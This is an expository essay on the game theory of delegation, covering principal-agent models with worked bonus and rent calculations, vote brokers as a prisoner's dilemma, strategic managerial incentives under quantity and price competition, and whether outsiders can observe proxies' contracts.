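# Acting through proxies: the game theory of delegation, indirect control and deceived intermediaries

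## Principals, proxies and the game between them

A proxy acts on another's behalf. It may be a broker, a lawyer, an ally with troops or a computer program that bids in an auction. Suppose a homeowner could negotiate with buyers herself but instead hires an agent to sell her house, promises him a share of the price and tells him what she hopes to get. The owner is the *principal*, the actor whose goals the arrangement serves and who could also have acted directly. The agent is the *proxy*. The buyer is the *outside party*, whose behaviour the owner wants to influence through the agent. In other cases the outside party is a rival firm, a victim, or a judge who will later ask who ordered what. The *instructions* are everything the principal tells the proxy about the task, including the goal, the facts, the risks and the reward. Economists usually call the proxy the agent, and they call the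 study of such arrangements principal-agent theory or agency theory.

*The Theory of Incentives I*, a textbook by Laffont and Martimort (2001), lists the ordinary motives for delegation: the gains from dividing up work and the principal's lack of time, ability, or a full grasp of a complicated problem. Delegation causes trouble only when the principal and agent have conflicting interests and the principal can't see everything the agent does and knows. If they wanted exactly the same thing, they would only have to keep each other informed. If their aims differed but the principal could see everything, she could write a contract that makes the agent do what she would have done. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), written for the economics prize that Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won for their work on contracts, makes the same point with car insurance. A fully insured driver may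 grow careless, and the insurer cannot see every careless act.

### The terms

In game theory, a situation is a game when each party's best choice depends on what the others do. A player's *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player, including money, trouble, danger and conscience. An agent who earns 6,000 on the sale but would have paid 2,000 to skip the weekends of viewings has a payoff of 4,000. Money alone can be a poor measure of payoff. Chester Barnard, a telephone company president who wrote an early theory of management in 1938, thought material incentives were almost negligible unless other incentives reinforced them.

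A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the buyer will pay at most 300,000, the best response for an agent on commission is to ask for 300,000. In a *Nash equilibrium* every player is making a best response to the others, so nobody can gain by changing only their own action. Suppose the owner would rather keep the house than sell it for less than 270,000, and the buyer's limit is 300,000. If the seller's side insists on 290,000 and the buyer offers at most 290,000, they are in equilibrium, because the seller would lose the sale by asking for more and the buyer would lose the house by offering less. The same holds at 275,000 and at every other price between the two limits. Nash equilibrium therefore narrows the possible outcomes but often doesn't identify a single one.

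Some equilibria also rest on threats that nobody would carry out. *Subgame perfection* removes them by requiring each player's plan to be a best response from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. A buyer may swear to walk away from any price above 275,000, but if the final offer is 290,000 for a house worth 300,000 to him, he will take it. In the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, Rasmusen (2005) requires subgame perfection because without it, an agent could vow to reject any contract that did not give him all the gains from trade, and the principal would have to believe him.

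*Hidden action*, or moral hazard (an old insurance term), means that the proxy does something after the agreement that the principal cannot see. Adam Smith gave an example in 1776. French landowners complained that their sharecroppers used the landowners' cattle for carting, where the sharecroppers kept all the profit, instead of for cultivation, where they had to split it. Rasmusen points out that unseen effort is harmless if the result tracks effort exactly, because the principal can then pay for the result and get the effort she wants without watching. The difficulty starts when luck also affects the result. A house may stand unsold because the agent is lazy or because the season is bad, and the owner cannot tell which.

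With *hidden information*, the proxy knows something the principal does not, as when the advocate knows better than the client how hard the case is. Economists call this adverse selection when the proxy has the information before the two agree on terms.

Any bargain with a proxy has to meet two conditions. The *participation constraint* requires that the proxy expect to do at least as well by accepting the task as by taking his "outside option", the term used in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025). An agent who can earn 5,000 on another listing will not take this one for 4,000. Barnard saw that this condition can still apply long after the proxy has signed, because people obey an order only if, when it arrives, they think it compatible with their own interests on the whole. The *incentive constraint* requires that the proxy, having accepted, expect to do best by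 acting as the principal wants. A flat fee of 6,000 may persuade the agent to sign but give him no reason to show the house on a Sunday.

Rasmusen illustrates both conditions with a story inspired by Mel Brooks's film *The Producers*. Investors fund a Broadway producer who can gain 50 by embezzling. He has 100 if he turns the job down. The contract must make honest work at least as good for him as turning the job down, or he will decline, and at least as good as embezzling, or he will steal. The investors see only the show's revenue: 500 for a hit run honestly, 100 for a hit he stole from, and a loss of 100 for a flop in either case. They can therefore base his pay only on revenue, and they can infer nothing about his honesty from a flop.

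*Rent* is what the proxy earns above the minimum he would have accepted. A builder who can do a job for 70 but could pass for one who needs 100 will not reveal his true cost for nothing, and whatever he keeps of the extra 30 is rent. In the basic model of Laffont and Martimort, a principal who knows the proxy's cost pays exactly that cost, so delegation leaves her no worse off than doing the task herself at the same cost. Rents appear when she does not know his cost. Hidden action can also produce rents if she cannot fine the proxy for failing.

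*Commitment* is a step that binds a player to later behaviour it would not otherwise choose, and so changes what others do. An owner who signs away her right to sell below 290,000 may get 290,000 from a buyer who would otherwise have waited for her to lower her price. *Cheap talk* is a statement that binds nobody and has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, such as the agent's remark that another couple is very interested. It can still carry information when the speaker has no reason to mislead, which is why the buyer believes the agent about the time of the viewing.

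### Writing the game down

Rasmusen describes every game by its players, order of play and payoffs. In his simplest principal-agent game, the principal offers a wage, the agent accepts or rejects it, an agent who accepts chooses his effort, and output follows. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same sequence of offer, acceptance and action. A model of a proxy relationship must also specify a few other things, most importantly what happens if the principal does the job herself.

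The following figures make the entries concrete, and later calculations will reuse them. Success at some task is worth 100 to the principal. If she acts directly, she is certain to succeed, at a cost of 60. A proxy's effort costs him 20 and raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8.

| What to write down | The house sale | The numerical example |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves when | The owner sells the house herself or offers an agent terms; he accepts or refuses, then works hard or does not; the buyer bids or walks away | The principal acts directly or offers pay; the proxy accepts or refuses, then makes the effort or does not; chance settles the result |
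| Who sees what | The agent knows the local market; the owner sees the bids but few of the viewings; the buyer may not know the agent's terms | The principal sees success or failure and never the effort |
| Who can bind themselves | Owner and agent, by written contract; the buyer only once he signs | The principal can promise pay that depends on the result; the proxy cannot bind himself to effort |
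| What each gets at each ending | The price less commission; the commission less trouble; the house less the price | Principal: 100 or 0, less the pay. Proxy: the pay, less 20 if he made the effort |
| What each gets if the principal acts directly | The owner keeps the commission and loses her weekends; the agent takes another listing | Principal: 100 − 60 = 40. Proxy: his outside option |

Several entries depend on a judgement. Textbook models usually let the principal make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which gives her all the bargaining power. Rasmusen defends this as a convenience, since the modeller can imitate a stronger agent by raising the value of his outside option. The defence is fair, but the modeller then has to set that value carefully, because a proxy whom nobody can replace will not work for the bare minimum.

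The assumption that contracts will be enforced deserves more suspicion. The standard contract relies on a court to punish whoever breaks it, but a court can only enforce what it can observe. In Rasmusen's example, no judge will uphold a promise to pay a barber $50 if the haircut is especially good and $10 otherwise. Laffont and Martimort concede that judges may need incentives too. They suggest that judges want to keep a good reputation, but admit that this solution is awkward, because reputation might then replace the contract as well. A government that pays a militia abroad and a man who hires another to commit a crime have no court to appeal to. Unless the parties in such cases expect to deal with each other again or care about their reputations, a promise of payment after the job is cheap talk, and the third row of the table is close to empty.

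Of the principal's options, textbooks most often leave out acting directly. In Rasmusen's game, the principal gets zero if the agent rejects the contract. In the numerical example, she gets 40 by acting herself, so any use of a proxy has to earn her more than that. *Gaining Control by Losing Control* models the choice between acting directly and delegating. The principal can either perform an early task herself, such as raising capital, or delegate it to the agent, but only the agent can perform the later task of implementation. Shirking is more common when she delegates the early task, but the prospect of it sometimes lets her allocate the organisation's effort more efficiently than when she does the task herself.

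### Two relationships in every case

Every proxy arrangement raises two questions: whether the proxy will do the work for the principal, and how outsiders will react to the two of them. Basic agency models cover only the dealings between principal and proxy, plus chance, which modellers call Nature and which adds noise to the result. Unlike chance, a buyer, a rival or an enemy may well change the odds after learning who got the job. The figures of 0.3 and 0.8 above are based on the assumption that no outsider does this.

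A contract clause can make an agent work harder but weaken the principal's position with outsiders. Suppose the owner promises the agent a bonus if the sale closes by the end of June. He works harder in May, as she wanted, but a buyer who hears of the bonus waits until the last week of June and then bids low, knowing that the agent will press the owner to accept. If the buyer never hears of it, the owner gets the extra effort without the low bid, so it matters a good deal whether outsiders can see the terms. Conversely, a stubborn agent is tiresome to employ but may get a better price, which is why some principals use delegates as a form of commitment. Someone who checks only whether the proxy is loyal and hard-working will miss these effects on outsiders.

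### When the principal knows more

Standard agency theory is about a proxy who knows more than the principal. Laffont and Martimort treat delegating a task to an agent with private information as the starting point of the field, and Rasmusen even defines the principal as the less informed player. By that definition, a haulier who knows that a cargo is explosive but tells the driver it is flour would not be the principal. When the proxy is deceived, the principal is the one who knows more, and the proxy bears the consequences of not knowing.

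Economic theory also covers the reversed case, in which the principal knows more than the agent, but gives it less attention. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) sorts problems by who is informed and who acts. In screening, the less informed party makes the decision, while in signalling the informed party acts, like a seller who chooses what to reveal about her goods. In the hidden-action problem, the difficulty is that the agent has no interest of his own in the outcome. A principal who conceals a danger from her proxy is like the seller when she makes the offer, and like an ordinary employer once she can no longer see what the proxy does. Laffont and Martimort treat this "informed principal" as an extension in their final chapter.

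Deceiving a proxy is hard because the offer itself can reveal the secret. A courier who is told that a parcel contains books, but is offered ten times the usual fee, learns something from the fee. Modellers must therefore decide how much the proxy infers. In *Opaque Contracts*, Haupt and Hitzig (2023) assume that he infers nothing beyond what he is told. In their opening example, a firm pays bonuses in two divisions of equal size, and each dollar of bonus costs it four times as much in one as in the other. Each met target is worth 1 to the firm. The firm truthfully announces that half of all employees who meet their target will get a bonus of 1/4 and the other half a bonus of 2, but does not mention that everyone in the expensive division gets the low bonus. Employees in both divisions expect the average bonus, so they work equally hard. The firm earns about 0.60 per employee, against about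 0.58 when it tells each division its own terms.

The gain is small, and it depends on employees not realizing that the division decides. It also shrinks towards zero as employees become more averse to risk, because the firm has to pay them for the uncertainty it has created. But the example shows that a principal can profit from a proxy's ignorance without making a false statement, which is one reason to distinguish lying from other ways of misleading.

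### The order of the questions

The first question in judging a particular arrangement is whether using a proxy is better than acting directly. If it is, the principal has to choose a proxy, and the best choice may be one whose goals differ from hers or one who will draw the blame. Then she must decide how much power to give it and how to control it. She should decide what to tell it about the task only after that, because the value of a secret or a lie depends on what the proxy can do and what it would have done had it known the truth. The last question is what consequences a lie has while the proxy believes it and after the proxy discovers the truth.

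## Comparing the cost of acting directly with the cost of using a proxy

Deciding whether using a proxy is better than acting directly takes only simple arithmetic. Most mistakes come from leaving out a cost, often one that no one bills for.

### What a proxy saves and what he costs

Using a proxy is often easier because the proxy already knows something the principal would have to find out. In an example from *Delegation without Priors* (2026), a firm's headquarters has authority over investment, but a local manager can see whether the market justifies expanding, and by how much. Other proxies can do the work with less effort than the principal, like a courier who already passes the address every morning. Some have access that the principal lacks. A party leader in the capital doesn't know which voters in a distant town are wavering, but a local broker may have known them for years. The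 principal's attention is also limited, so she can benefit from delegating a job that she does better than anyone else if doing it herself would keep her from several others.

The principal has to weigh these savings against the proxy's pay, including any rent, and the losses from his errors. Some errors are honest mistakes that she would not have made. Others come from his own preferences: the local manager may like running a large operation and invest more than headquarters would want. Laffont and Martimort quote the economist Kenneth Arrow on why this is hard to prevent. The principal chose the agent for his specialised knowledge, so she can never hope to check his performance completely.

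Supervising an agent costs the principal money and affects how much she has to pay him. In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018), the principal therefore minimises the sum of the agent's expected pay and the cost of gathering information about his performance.

The same costs arise when the proxy is a program. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers software agents that carry out tasks with large language models and may bill for the computation they use. Paying this bill does little to reward effort the principal can't see. The principal also leaves the choice of model to the agent. If she instead pays the agent a share of the result's value, it switches from one model to another when that share reaches a threshold.

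### The numerical example, solved

In the example, success is worth 100 to the principal, and acting directly leaves her with 40. A proxy's effort costs him 20 and raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose the proxy could earn nothing elsewhere, the principal cannot fine him, and both care only about average payoffs.

If she can see his effort, she offers him 20 on condition that he makes the effort. That just compensates him for it, so he accepts. She expects 0.8 × 100 = 80 from the task and, after paying him, expects to keep 80 − 20 = 60.

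If she cannot see his effort, a flat payment of 20 is wasted. He takes the money and does nothing, and she is left with 30 − 20 = 10. She has to pay for success instead. Call the bonus *w*. He collects it with probability 0.8 if he makes the effort and 0.3 if he doesn't, so effort is worth his while when

(0.8 − 0.3) × *w* ≥ 20, which means *w* ≥ 40.

At a bonus of 40 he is indifferent between making the effort and not, and with a penny more he would make it. She keeps 60 from each success, so her expected gain is 0.8 × 60 = 48. He expects 0.8 × 40 = 32 in pay, less 20 for the effort, which leaves him a rent of 12.

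The proxy's rent is 12 because he could earn that much by accepting the contract and doing nothing. He would still have a 0.3 chance of succeeding and collecting the bonus of 40, and 0.3 × 40 = 12. Any bonus that makes effort worthwhile must leave him at least as well off as he would be if he did nothing. In Laffont and Martimort's general version, the bonus equals the cost of effort divided by the resulting increase in the chance of success, and the rent equals the bonus times the chance of success without effort. A proxy who had 12 of his own money to forfeit on failure would earn no rent.

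*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar ratio for control engineering, where the principal tests a record of the system's behavior for signs of effort. The agent's reward for passing is the extra cost of effort divided by how much effort raises the chance of passing, before adjustments for delay and for how the agent values money.

The principal can also pay nothing and accept that the proxy will make no effort. She then expects 30.

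| Arrangement | Chance of success | Principal gets | Proxy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal acts directly at a cost of 60 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Proxy, visible effort, pay of 20 | 0.8 | 60 | 0 |
| Proxy, hidden effort, bonus of 40 | 0.8 | 48 | 12 |
| Proxy, no pay and no effort | 0.3 | 30 | 0 |

### When the answer changes

When the principal cannot see the proxy's effort, using him costs her 52 in all: 20 in expected failures, 20 to compensate him for his effort and 12 in rent. She therefore does better with the proxy only if acting directly would cost her more than 52. If she could see his effort, she would not have to pay the rent, and the threshold would be 40.

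Suppose direct action costs 45. She keeps 55 by acting herself and would keep only 48 by delegating, so she doesn't delegate, even though the proxy's work would have produced 60 for the two of them together. Di Tillio's *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* gives an example of the same gap with a firm and a manager. A minimum wage of 100 euros lowers the firm's profit from 1,875 to 1,800, and the manager gains the missing 75. Their combined gain is unchanged if the firm goes ahead. But if the firm has an alternative worth 1,850, it drops the project, even though the project would have created more value. Risk aversion causes a loss even when the project goes ahead. A manager who dislikes uncertain pay needs extra money to accept it, which lowers the firm's profit but only compensates him for the risk.

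The rent of 12 is also the most the principal should spend on monitoring the proxy's effort. If monitoring costs 5, she can pay him a flat 20 for effort and keep 55. If it costs 15, she does better to leave him unmonitored and pay the bonus. Delegating with the bonus brings her 48, compared with 40 from acting directly, so if explaining the task and drawing up the contract cost her more than 8, she should do the job herself.

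The proxy's rent is expensive mainly when he has poor alternatives. If he could earn 10 elsewhere, visible effort would cost her 30 and leave her with 50. With hidden effort, the bonus of 40 already gives him 12, so he would still accept it and she would still keep 48, only 2 less than with visible effort.

They also depend on luck. Suppose a proxy succeeds half the time without trying and 80 per cent of the time if he tries. To make him try, the bonus must rise to 20 / 0.3, or about 67, which would leave the principal only about 27 on average. She does better to pay nothing and expect 50. His effort would add 30 to her expected gain at a cost to him of 20, but she won't pay for it because most of the bonus would reward successes he would have had anyway.

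The principal's limited attention can matter more than all of this. Suppose she has time either to do one task herself or to supervise *k* proxies on *k* similar tasks. Acting directly brings her 40, while using proxies brings her 48*k*. Two proxies bring her 96. Three bring her 144, which is more than she could make alone even if acting directly cost her nothing. Even two idle, unpaid proxies would bring her 60, more than the 40 from her own work. These gains are possible only if there are enough tasks worth 100 each and supervising the second proxy doesn't worsen her supervision of the first.

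### When a rival can hire a proxy too: vote brokers

In nineteenth-century Britain and America, parties competed by hiring electoral agents, or brokers, to bribe voters and to "treat" them with food and drink. In Britain the candidate often paid. Stokes, Dunning and colleagues (2012), in *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism*, compare such spending with benefits that a party gives directly to everyone in an income group. No broker takes a share of direct benefits, but some go to loyal voters who need no persuading and to opponents whom no benefit will move. A broker can match the bribe to the voter, but he keeps some of the money and spends some on the wrong people. On this comparison, a party should hire brokers when they waste less money than direct spending does.

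*Catalyst or Cause?* (Camp, Dixit and Stokes, 2014) adds the other party's response by modelling two equally placed parties competing for an office worth *V*. A party without an agent spends the same amount on every voter. If it hires an agent, it gives him a budget and promises him a bonus if it wins. He targets the money better and uses it more effectively, but he spends more on the party's core supporters than its leaders would like because he enjoys having a large personal following. The agents are local party men who earn more than they could elsewhere, so they too collect a rent.

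The model's *Mathematical Appendix* gives payoffs for many cases. The rounded payoffs below are for an office worth 100 and the largest advantage for agents that the appendix considers. Each entry is the payoff to the party making the choice.

| | Rival has no agent | Rival has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Party hires no agent | 47.5 | 15.4 |
| Party hires an agent | 75.5 | 31.5 |

Each party is better off hiring an agent whatever its rival does. Hiring raises its payoff from 47.5 to 75.5 if the rival has no agent, and from 15.4 to 31.5 if the rival has one. So both parties hire, and both get 31.5 when they could have had 47.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the choice that is best for each player leaves all of them worse off. Each party still wins half the time, but it now spends 9.7 on voters and an expected 8.9 on the agent's bonus, instead of the 2.5 it would spend if neither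 had an agent. Competition also raises the bonus a party must promise to keep its agent loyal, from 6.5 when only one party has an agent to 17.7 when both do.

The algebra shows how general the result is. Let θ measure how strongly money moves the odds, so that spending 1 per cent more relative to the rival shifts the odds by θ per cent. Write θₚ for a party acting alone and θₐ for one with an agent. Let Ω measure how far the agent's taste for core supporters distorts his spending, with zero meaning no distortion. Each party's payoff is

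- ½ (1 − θₚ/2) *V* if neither hires an agent;
- ½ (1 − θₐ/(2 + θₐΩ)) *V* if both do.

Both parties lose by hiring agents when 2(θₐ − θₚ) > θₐθₚΩ, that is, when agents are sufficiently better than the parties at turning money into votes. This skill makes an agent attractive to each party, but it also makes the contest more expensive for both.

A dilemma also requires that each party want to hire an agent, which isn't always the case. If agents are no more productive than the parties, neither party hires, because hiring one while the rival has none cuts a party's payoff from 47.5 to 44.9. Neither party hires when the office is worth only 4, either. Even with the largest advantage for agents, hiring one then raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to only 0.55, compared with 0.84 when the office is worth 100, and the extra votes are worth less than the cost of hiring.

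A party in the dilemma can't get out of it alone, because its payoff falls from 31.5 to 15.4 if it dismisses its agent while its rival keeps one. In a 1915 passage quoted by Stokes and colleagues, the historian Charles Seymour described British candidates in this position. Most disliked the expense of bribery, but a few always paid freely for their seats, so the others hired agents to protect themselves. Parliament passed effective limits on election spending in 1883. Camp and colleagues argue that such a law can let each side trust the other to switch to a cheaper way of campaigning.

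The record fits this account. Formal charges of electoral corruption averaged 67 per election between 1832 and 1880 and nine between 1885 and 1900. Agents' share of campaign spending fell from nearly 30 per cent in 1885 to under 10 per cent half a century later. But Stokes and colleagues give more weight to industrialisation, which made the electorate larger and richer and gave candidates cheaper ways to reach voters directly. Rix (2014) notes that the reforms of 1884–85 also greatly extended the vote and redrew the electoral map. Because so much changed within a few years, the law's effect can't be isolated from the British case. The payoffs in the table are illustrations, not estimates from real campaigns.

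Camp (2015) argues in *Cultivating Effective Brokers* that party leaders need effective brokers, but that these brokers create weaknesses that can make the party lose votes or even the election.

### Mistakes in the comparison

The easiest mistake is to count only the cost of the proxy's effort and leave out his rent. A principal who does this in the numerical example expects 60 from delegating but gets 48. If direct action costs 45, she will hire the proxy and end up 7 worse off than if she had acted herself. An outside observer can make the opposite mistake and count the rent as a loss to the two of them together. The principal loses 12, but the proxy receives it, so their combined payoff is unchanged.

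Comparing a proxy with doing nothing can also mislead. An unpaid, idle proxy brings in 30, which looks like a free gain but is less than the 40 from direct action. A party that hires an agent because it expects 75.5 makes a similar error, since it assumes that its rival will not hire one too.

Overconfident estimates can be worse, because a bonus that is slightly too small may produce no effort at all. Suppose effort raises the chance of success to only 0.75, not the estimated 0.8. A bonus of 40 then adds only 18 to the proxy's expected pay, less than the 20 that effort costs him, so he makes no effort. The principal gets 0.3 × 60 = 18 on average, less than she would get with no bonus. A bonus of 45 would still have induced effort, and would have cost her 4 more on average if the first estimate was right. If she has no reliable estimate of which circumstances will arise, *Delegation without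 Priors* suggests another standard. She compares each way of delegating with the best she could have done in each circumstance, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

A principal can also combine delegation with direct action. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) studies a principal who must pick one of several alternatives, such as job candidates. The proxy can see what each is worth, but she has to pay to find out. If she leaves the choice entirely to him, or relies only on her own inspections, she may get an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best policy would bring her. She can guarantee a reasonable fraction only by combining the two, for instance by letting him propose a candidate and then paying to inspect that one.

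## Choosing a proxy whose goals differ from one's own

So far, a proxy's own preferences have only cost the principal money, as with the local manager who invests too much. They can also help her, because an outside party acts on what it expects the proxy to do, and a proxy with different goals may do things the principal would not. Economists call the deliberate use of such proxies *strategic delegation*.

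The economist Thomas Schelling described the tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Extortionists use thugs or sadists to collect, and a government may conspicuously give authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows. An extortionist might not carry out a threat that has failed, since hurting a victim who has already refused to pay brings in nothing. A sadist will carry it out anyway, so the victim is more likely to pay.

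On the forum LessWrong, the user gwillen gives a milder example. A family-owned pizzeria has run out of pepperoni, so a customer offers the pepperoni price for a more expensive slice. The owner will probably accept, because she still makes a sale. A clerk in a chain store has no authority to accept, and nobody who does is at the counter, so the customer pays the menu price even if the clerk is neither greedy nor stubborn.

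In *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, Vickers (1985) applied Schelling's idea to companies. Firm B has a market to itself, and firm A is thinking of entering it. Entry is profitable for A only if B doesn't fight. Once A has entered, B makes more money by accommodating it than by fighting. A therefore enters, and B earns less than if A had stayed out. Now suppose B's owners leave the decision to a manager who would rather fight than lose market share. If A knows this, it stays out, so B never has to fight, and its owners earn more than they would with a manager who cared only about profit.

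### Competing on quantity

In the entry example, the manager never has to take the costly action he was hired to take. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study managers who must, and ask how far an owner should steer her manager away from maximising profit. Two firms sell the same product. Each owner first sets the terms of her manager's pay. The managers then learn each other's terms, see the state of the market, and simultaneously choose how much to produce (Cournot competition).

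An owner can base pay on a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with a weight of α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. If each unit costs *c* and the firm makes *q* units, the manager maximises

α × (revenue − *cq*) + (1 − α) × revenue = revenue − α*cq*.

He therefore behaves like a profit-maximiser whose unit cost is α*c*. For example, with a weight of 3/4 on profit, he acts as if a unit cost of 1/2 were 3/8.

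Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and each firm's true unit cost is 1/2. A manager who treats the cost as *k* and expects the rival to produce *r* does best by producing (1 − *k* − *r*)/2. If both managers use the true cost, each produces 1/6, because (1 − 1/2 − 1/6)/2 = 1/6. The price is then 2/3, and each firm earns (2/3 − 1/2) × 1/6 = 1/36.

Now one owner tells her manager to treat the cost as 3/8. He produces 1/4, and the rival, anticipating this, cuts its output to 1/8. Each output is a best response to the other: (1 − 3/8 − 1/8)/2 = 1/4, and (1 − 1/2 − 1/4)/2 = 1/8. The price falls to 5/8, so the firm's true margin drops from 1/6 to 1/8 per unit, but it sells 50% more and earns 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32, up from 1/36. The rival's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/64.

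The owner couldn't have achieved this by announcing that she would make 1/4. If the rival had believed her and made 1/8, she would have done best to make only 3/16. The rival knows that, so it wouldn't have cut its output to 1/8. Her manager has no reason to make less, because with a cost figure of 3/8 he wants to make 1/4.

She can also make her manager too aggressive. A manager who cared only about revenue would treat the cost as zero. He would produce 1/2 and drive the rival out, but the price would fall to 1/2 and his firm would earn nothing. If the rival's manager uses a cost figure of *j*, the best cost figure for her own manager is (2 − *j*)/4, which is 3/8 when *j* is 1/2.

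The rival's owner can do the same calculation. When each owner chooses the best reply to the other's figure, *k* = (2 − *k*)/4, so both managers use 2/5. Each firm produces 1/5 and earns 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50.

| | Cost figures | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers use the true cost | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 each (0.0278) |
| Only the first owner lowers the figure | 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 (0.0313) and 1/64 (0.0156) |
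| Both owners lower the figure | 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 each (0.0200) |

The first owner gained because the rival cut its output. When both managers are aggressive, neither firm cuts back, and the extra output just lowers the price. If only one owner went back to the true cost, she would earn even less, about 0.0178 instead of 0.0200. She is in the same trap as the political parties that hired vote brokers, though here customers benefit by buying more at a lower price. Users who misreport their costs to learning programs that compete for them end up with the same numbers.

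Fershtman and Judd show that when firms' costs differ, strategic pay shifts production towards the lower-cost firm, so the two may not lose equally. If the unit costs were 0.4 and 0.5, for example, the lower-cost firm's share of output would rise from 64 to 73 per cent, but both firms would earn less than with ordinary managers.

Fershtman and Judd argue that an owner distorts her manager's pay, rather than ordering him to make a certain amount, because she sets his pay before she knows how strong demand will be and wants him to adapt to it. They concede that without this uncertainty their analysis would be unconvincing, because owners could write quantities into the contracts and the result would be the ordinary Cournot outcome.

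The principal can also be a government. Fershtman and Judd cite work by James Brander and Barbara Spencer in which a government changes the incentives of its own country's firms so that foreign rivals behave differently. A manager's bias can arise without anyone planning it. In the model in *Sales or Profits* (Brady, 2025), the managers themselves choose whether to pursue profit or sales, and Brady cites his earlier result that a weakly governed firm may outperform a strongly governed one.

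### Competing on price

An aggressive manager helps in the quantity example because the rival's best reply to more output is to produce less. When firms compete on price, the best reply to a price increase is usually to raise one's own price. If one hotel raises its rates, the hotel across the street can raise its own and lose fewer guests than it would have before. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, an owner wants a manager who is less aggressive than she is. She pays him to keep sales low, so he sets a high price, which encourages the rival to raise its price too.

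Suppose each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and the unit cost is again 1/2. With ordinary managers, both firms charge 1 and earn 0.250. If one owner tells her manager to treat the cost as 0.567, she earns 0.251, while the rival, whose manager still uses the true cost, earns 0.259. If both owners exaggerate the cost, in equilibrium each tells her manager to treat it as about 0.568. Each firm then charges 1.045 and earns 0.260, so this time both owners gain, while customers pay higher prices.

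A similar analysis by Sklivas in 1987 found the same contrast. Strategic pay makes quantity competition look more like perfect competition and price competition look more like collusion. Someone who mistakes one kind of competition for the other will therefore recommend the wrong kind of manager. The same caution applies outside markets, where a thug is much more useful against people who give in to threats than against people who hit back.

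The contrast between price and quantity competition depends partly on what the owner can put in the contract. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same under either kind of competition. With linear demand and constant unit costs, owners need only base pay on a mix of their own firm's profit and its rival's. Fershtman and Judd exclude such contracts. A firm knows less about its competitor's accounts than about its own, and paying a manager to increase a competitor's profit could be illegal because it would make collusion easier.

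### When outsiders can't see the instructions

All these results assume that the rival knows the manager's instructions. Fershtman and Judd defend the assumption by pointing out that firms seldom change managers' contracts, so rivals would eventually learn each other's incentives by competing repeatedly. They don't model this learning.

In the quantity example, the owner wants the rival to know that the manager treats the cost as 3/8. If the rival doesn't know and still makes 1/6, the manager will make 11/48 and the firm will earn about 0.0239, less than the 0.0278 it would have earned with an ordinary manager.

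Showing the rival a contract isn't enough if the owner can secretly replace it. Suppose the rival believes that the manager is using a cost of 3/8 and therefore produces 1/8. The owner then does best to tell her manager the true cost in private. He produces 3/16, and she earns about 0.0352, more than the 1/32 she would earn if he followed the contract. But the rival can work this out, so it stops believing the contract, and both firms go back to producing 1/6 each.

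Katz (1991) generalized this objection in *Game-Playing Agents*. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, restate his result as saying that a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with or without proxies if outsiders can't observe the contracts. When the game has only one such outcome, as in the quantity example, the proxy makes no difference. Koçkesen and Ok consider this a serious problem for applied work on strategic delegation, because outsiders can't see most real contracts.

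Katz found an exception for contract terms that a principal includes only to motivate the proxy or share risk with him. These terms can commit the principal as a side effect, even when outsiders haven't seen the contract. For example, an outsider who knows that nobody can watch a salesman at work may guess that he earns a commission and expect him to push for a sale.

The evidence from executive pay is mixed. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Bloomfield finds descriptive evidence that firms adjust their production when rivals disclose that they pay executives for revenue. He finds no similar evidence for undisclosed contracts, as one would expect if secret terms cannot influence a rival. But *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tests a model in which owners reward or penalise managers for sales, and does not confirm its predictions.

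### When outsiders see the proxy but not his terms

An outsider often knows that he is dealing with a proxy without knowing the proxy's terms. A defendant can see that the plaintiff has hired a lawyer, but not how the lawyer will be paid. In Katz's model the principal must delegate, so the outsider learns nothing from the hiring itself. Koçkesen and Ok let the principal choose whether to delegate and let the outsider see her choice.

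In the main example, a proposer either keeps 5 dollars and offers a responder 1, or keeps 1 and offers her 5. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays for herself will accept 1 dollar, so the proposer offers 1. She would like to hire a tough proxy, whom she pays only if he refuses a low offer or accepts a high one. If the proposer could see this contract, he would offer 5. But she could also hire a weak proxy, whom she pays for accepting any offer, and the proposer can't tell which kind he faces.

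The proposer is sure of keeping 1 if he makes the high offer. The low offer brings him 5 if the proxy is weak and nothing if the proxy is tough, so he will make it if he thinks the chance of a weak proxy is more than 1/5. There are therefore two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume that any proxy was weak. In the other, she hires a tough proxy and the proposer makes the high offer.

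Koçkesen and Ok argue that the first kind is unreasonable. A weak proxy would get the responder the same dollar she could have had by herself, and she would have to pay for him. She would never hire one on purpose, so a proposer who meets a proxy should conclude that the proxy is tough. This is an example of *forward induction*, which treats a player's earlier choice as evidence of what she intends to do next. Koçkesen and Ok use a related argument to prove a more general result. If the original game has a Nash equilibrium in which the outsider acts sensibly and the principal does better than she would by playing herself, and if hiring is cheap enough, she will delegate and gain from it.

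The argument is persuasive only if the principal has no other reason to hire a proxy. Koçkesen and Ok exclude other reasons by assuming that the task takes no effort and that the proxy knows no more than the principal. If a busy plaintiff sends a lawyer to every meeting, sending one to this meeting reveals little about the lawyer's instructions. The argument also fails in the quantity example, because there is no second equilibrium for the outsider to infer.

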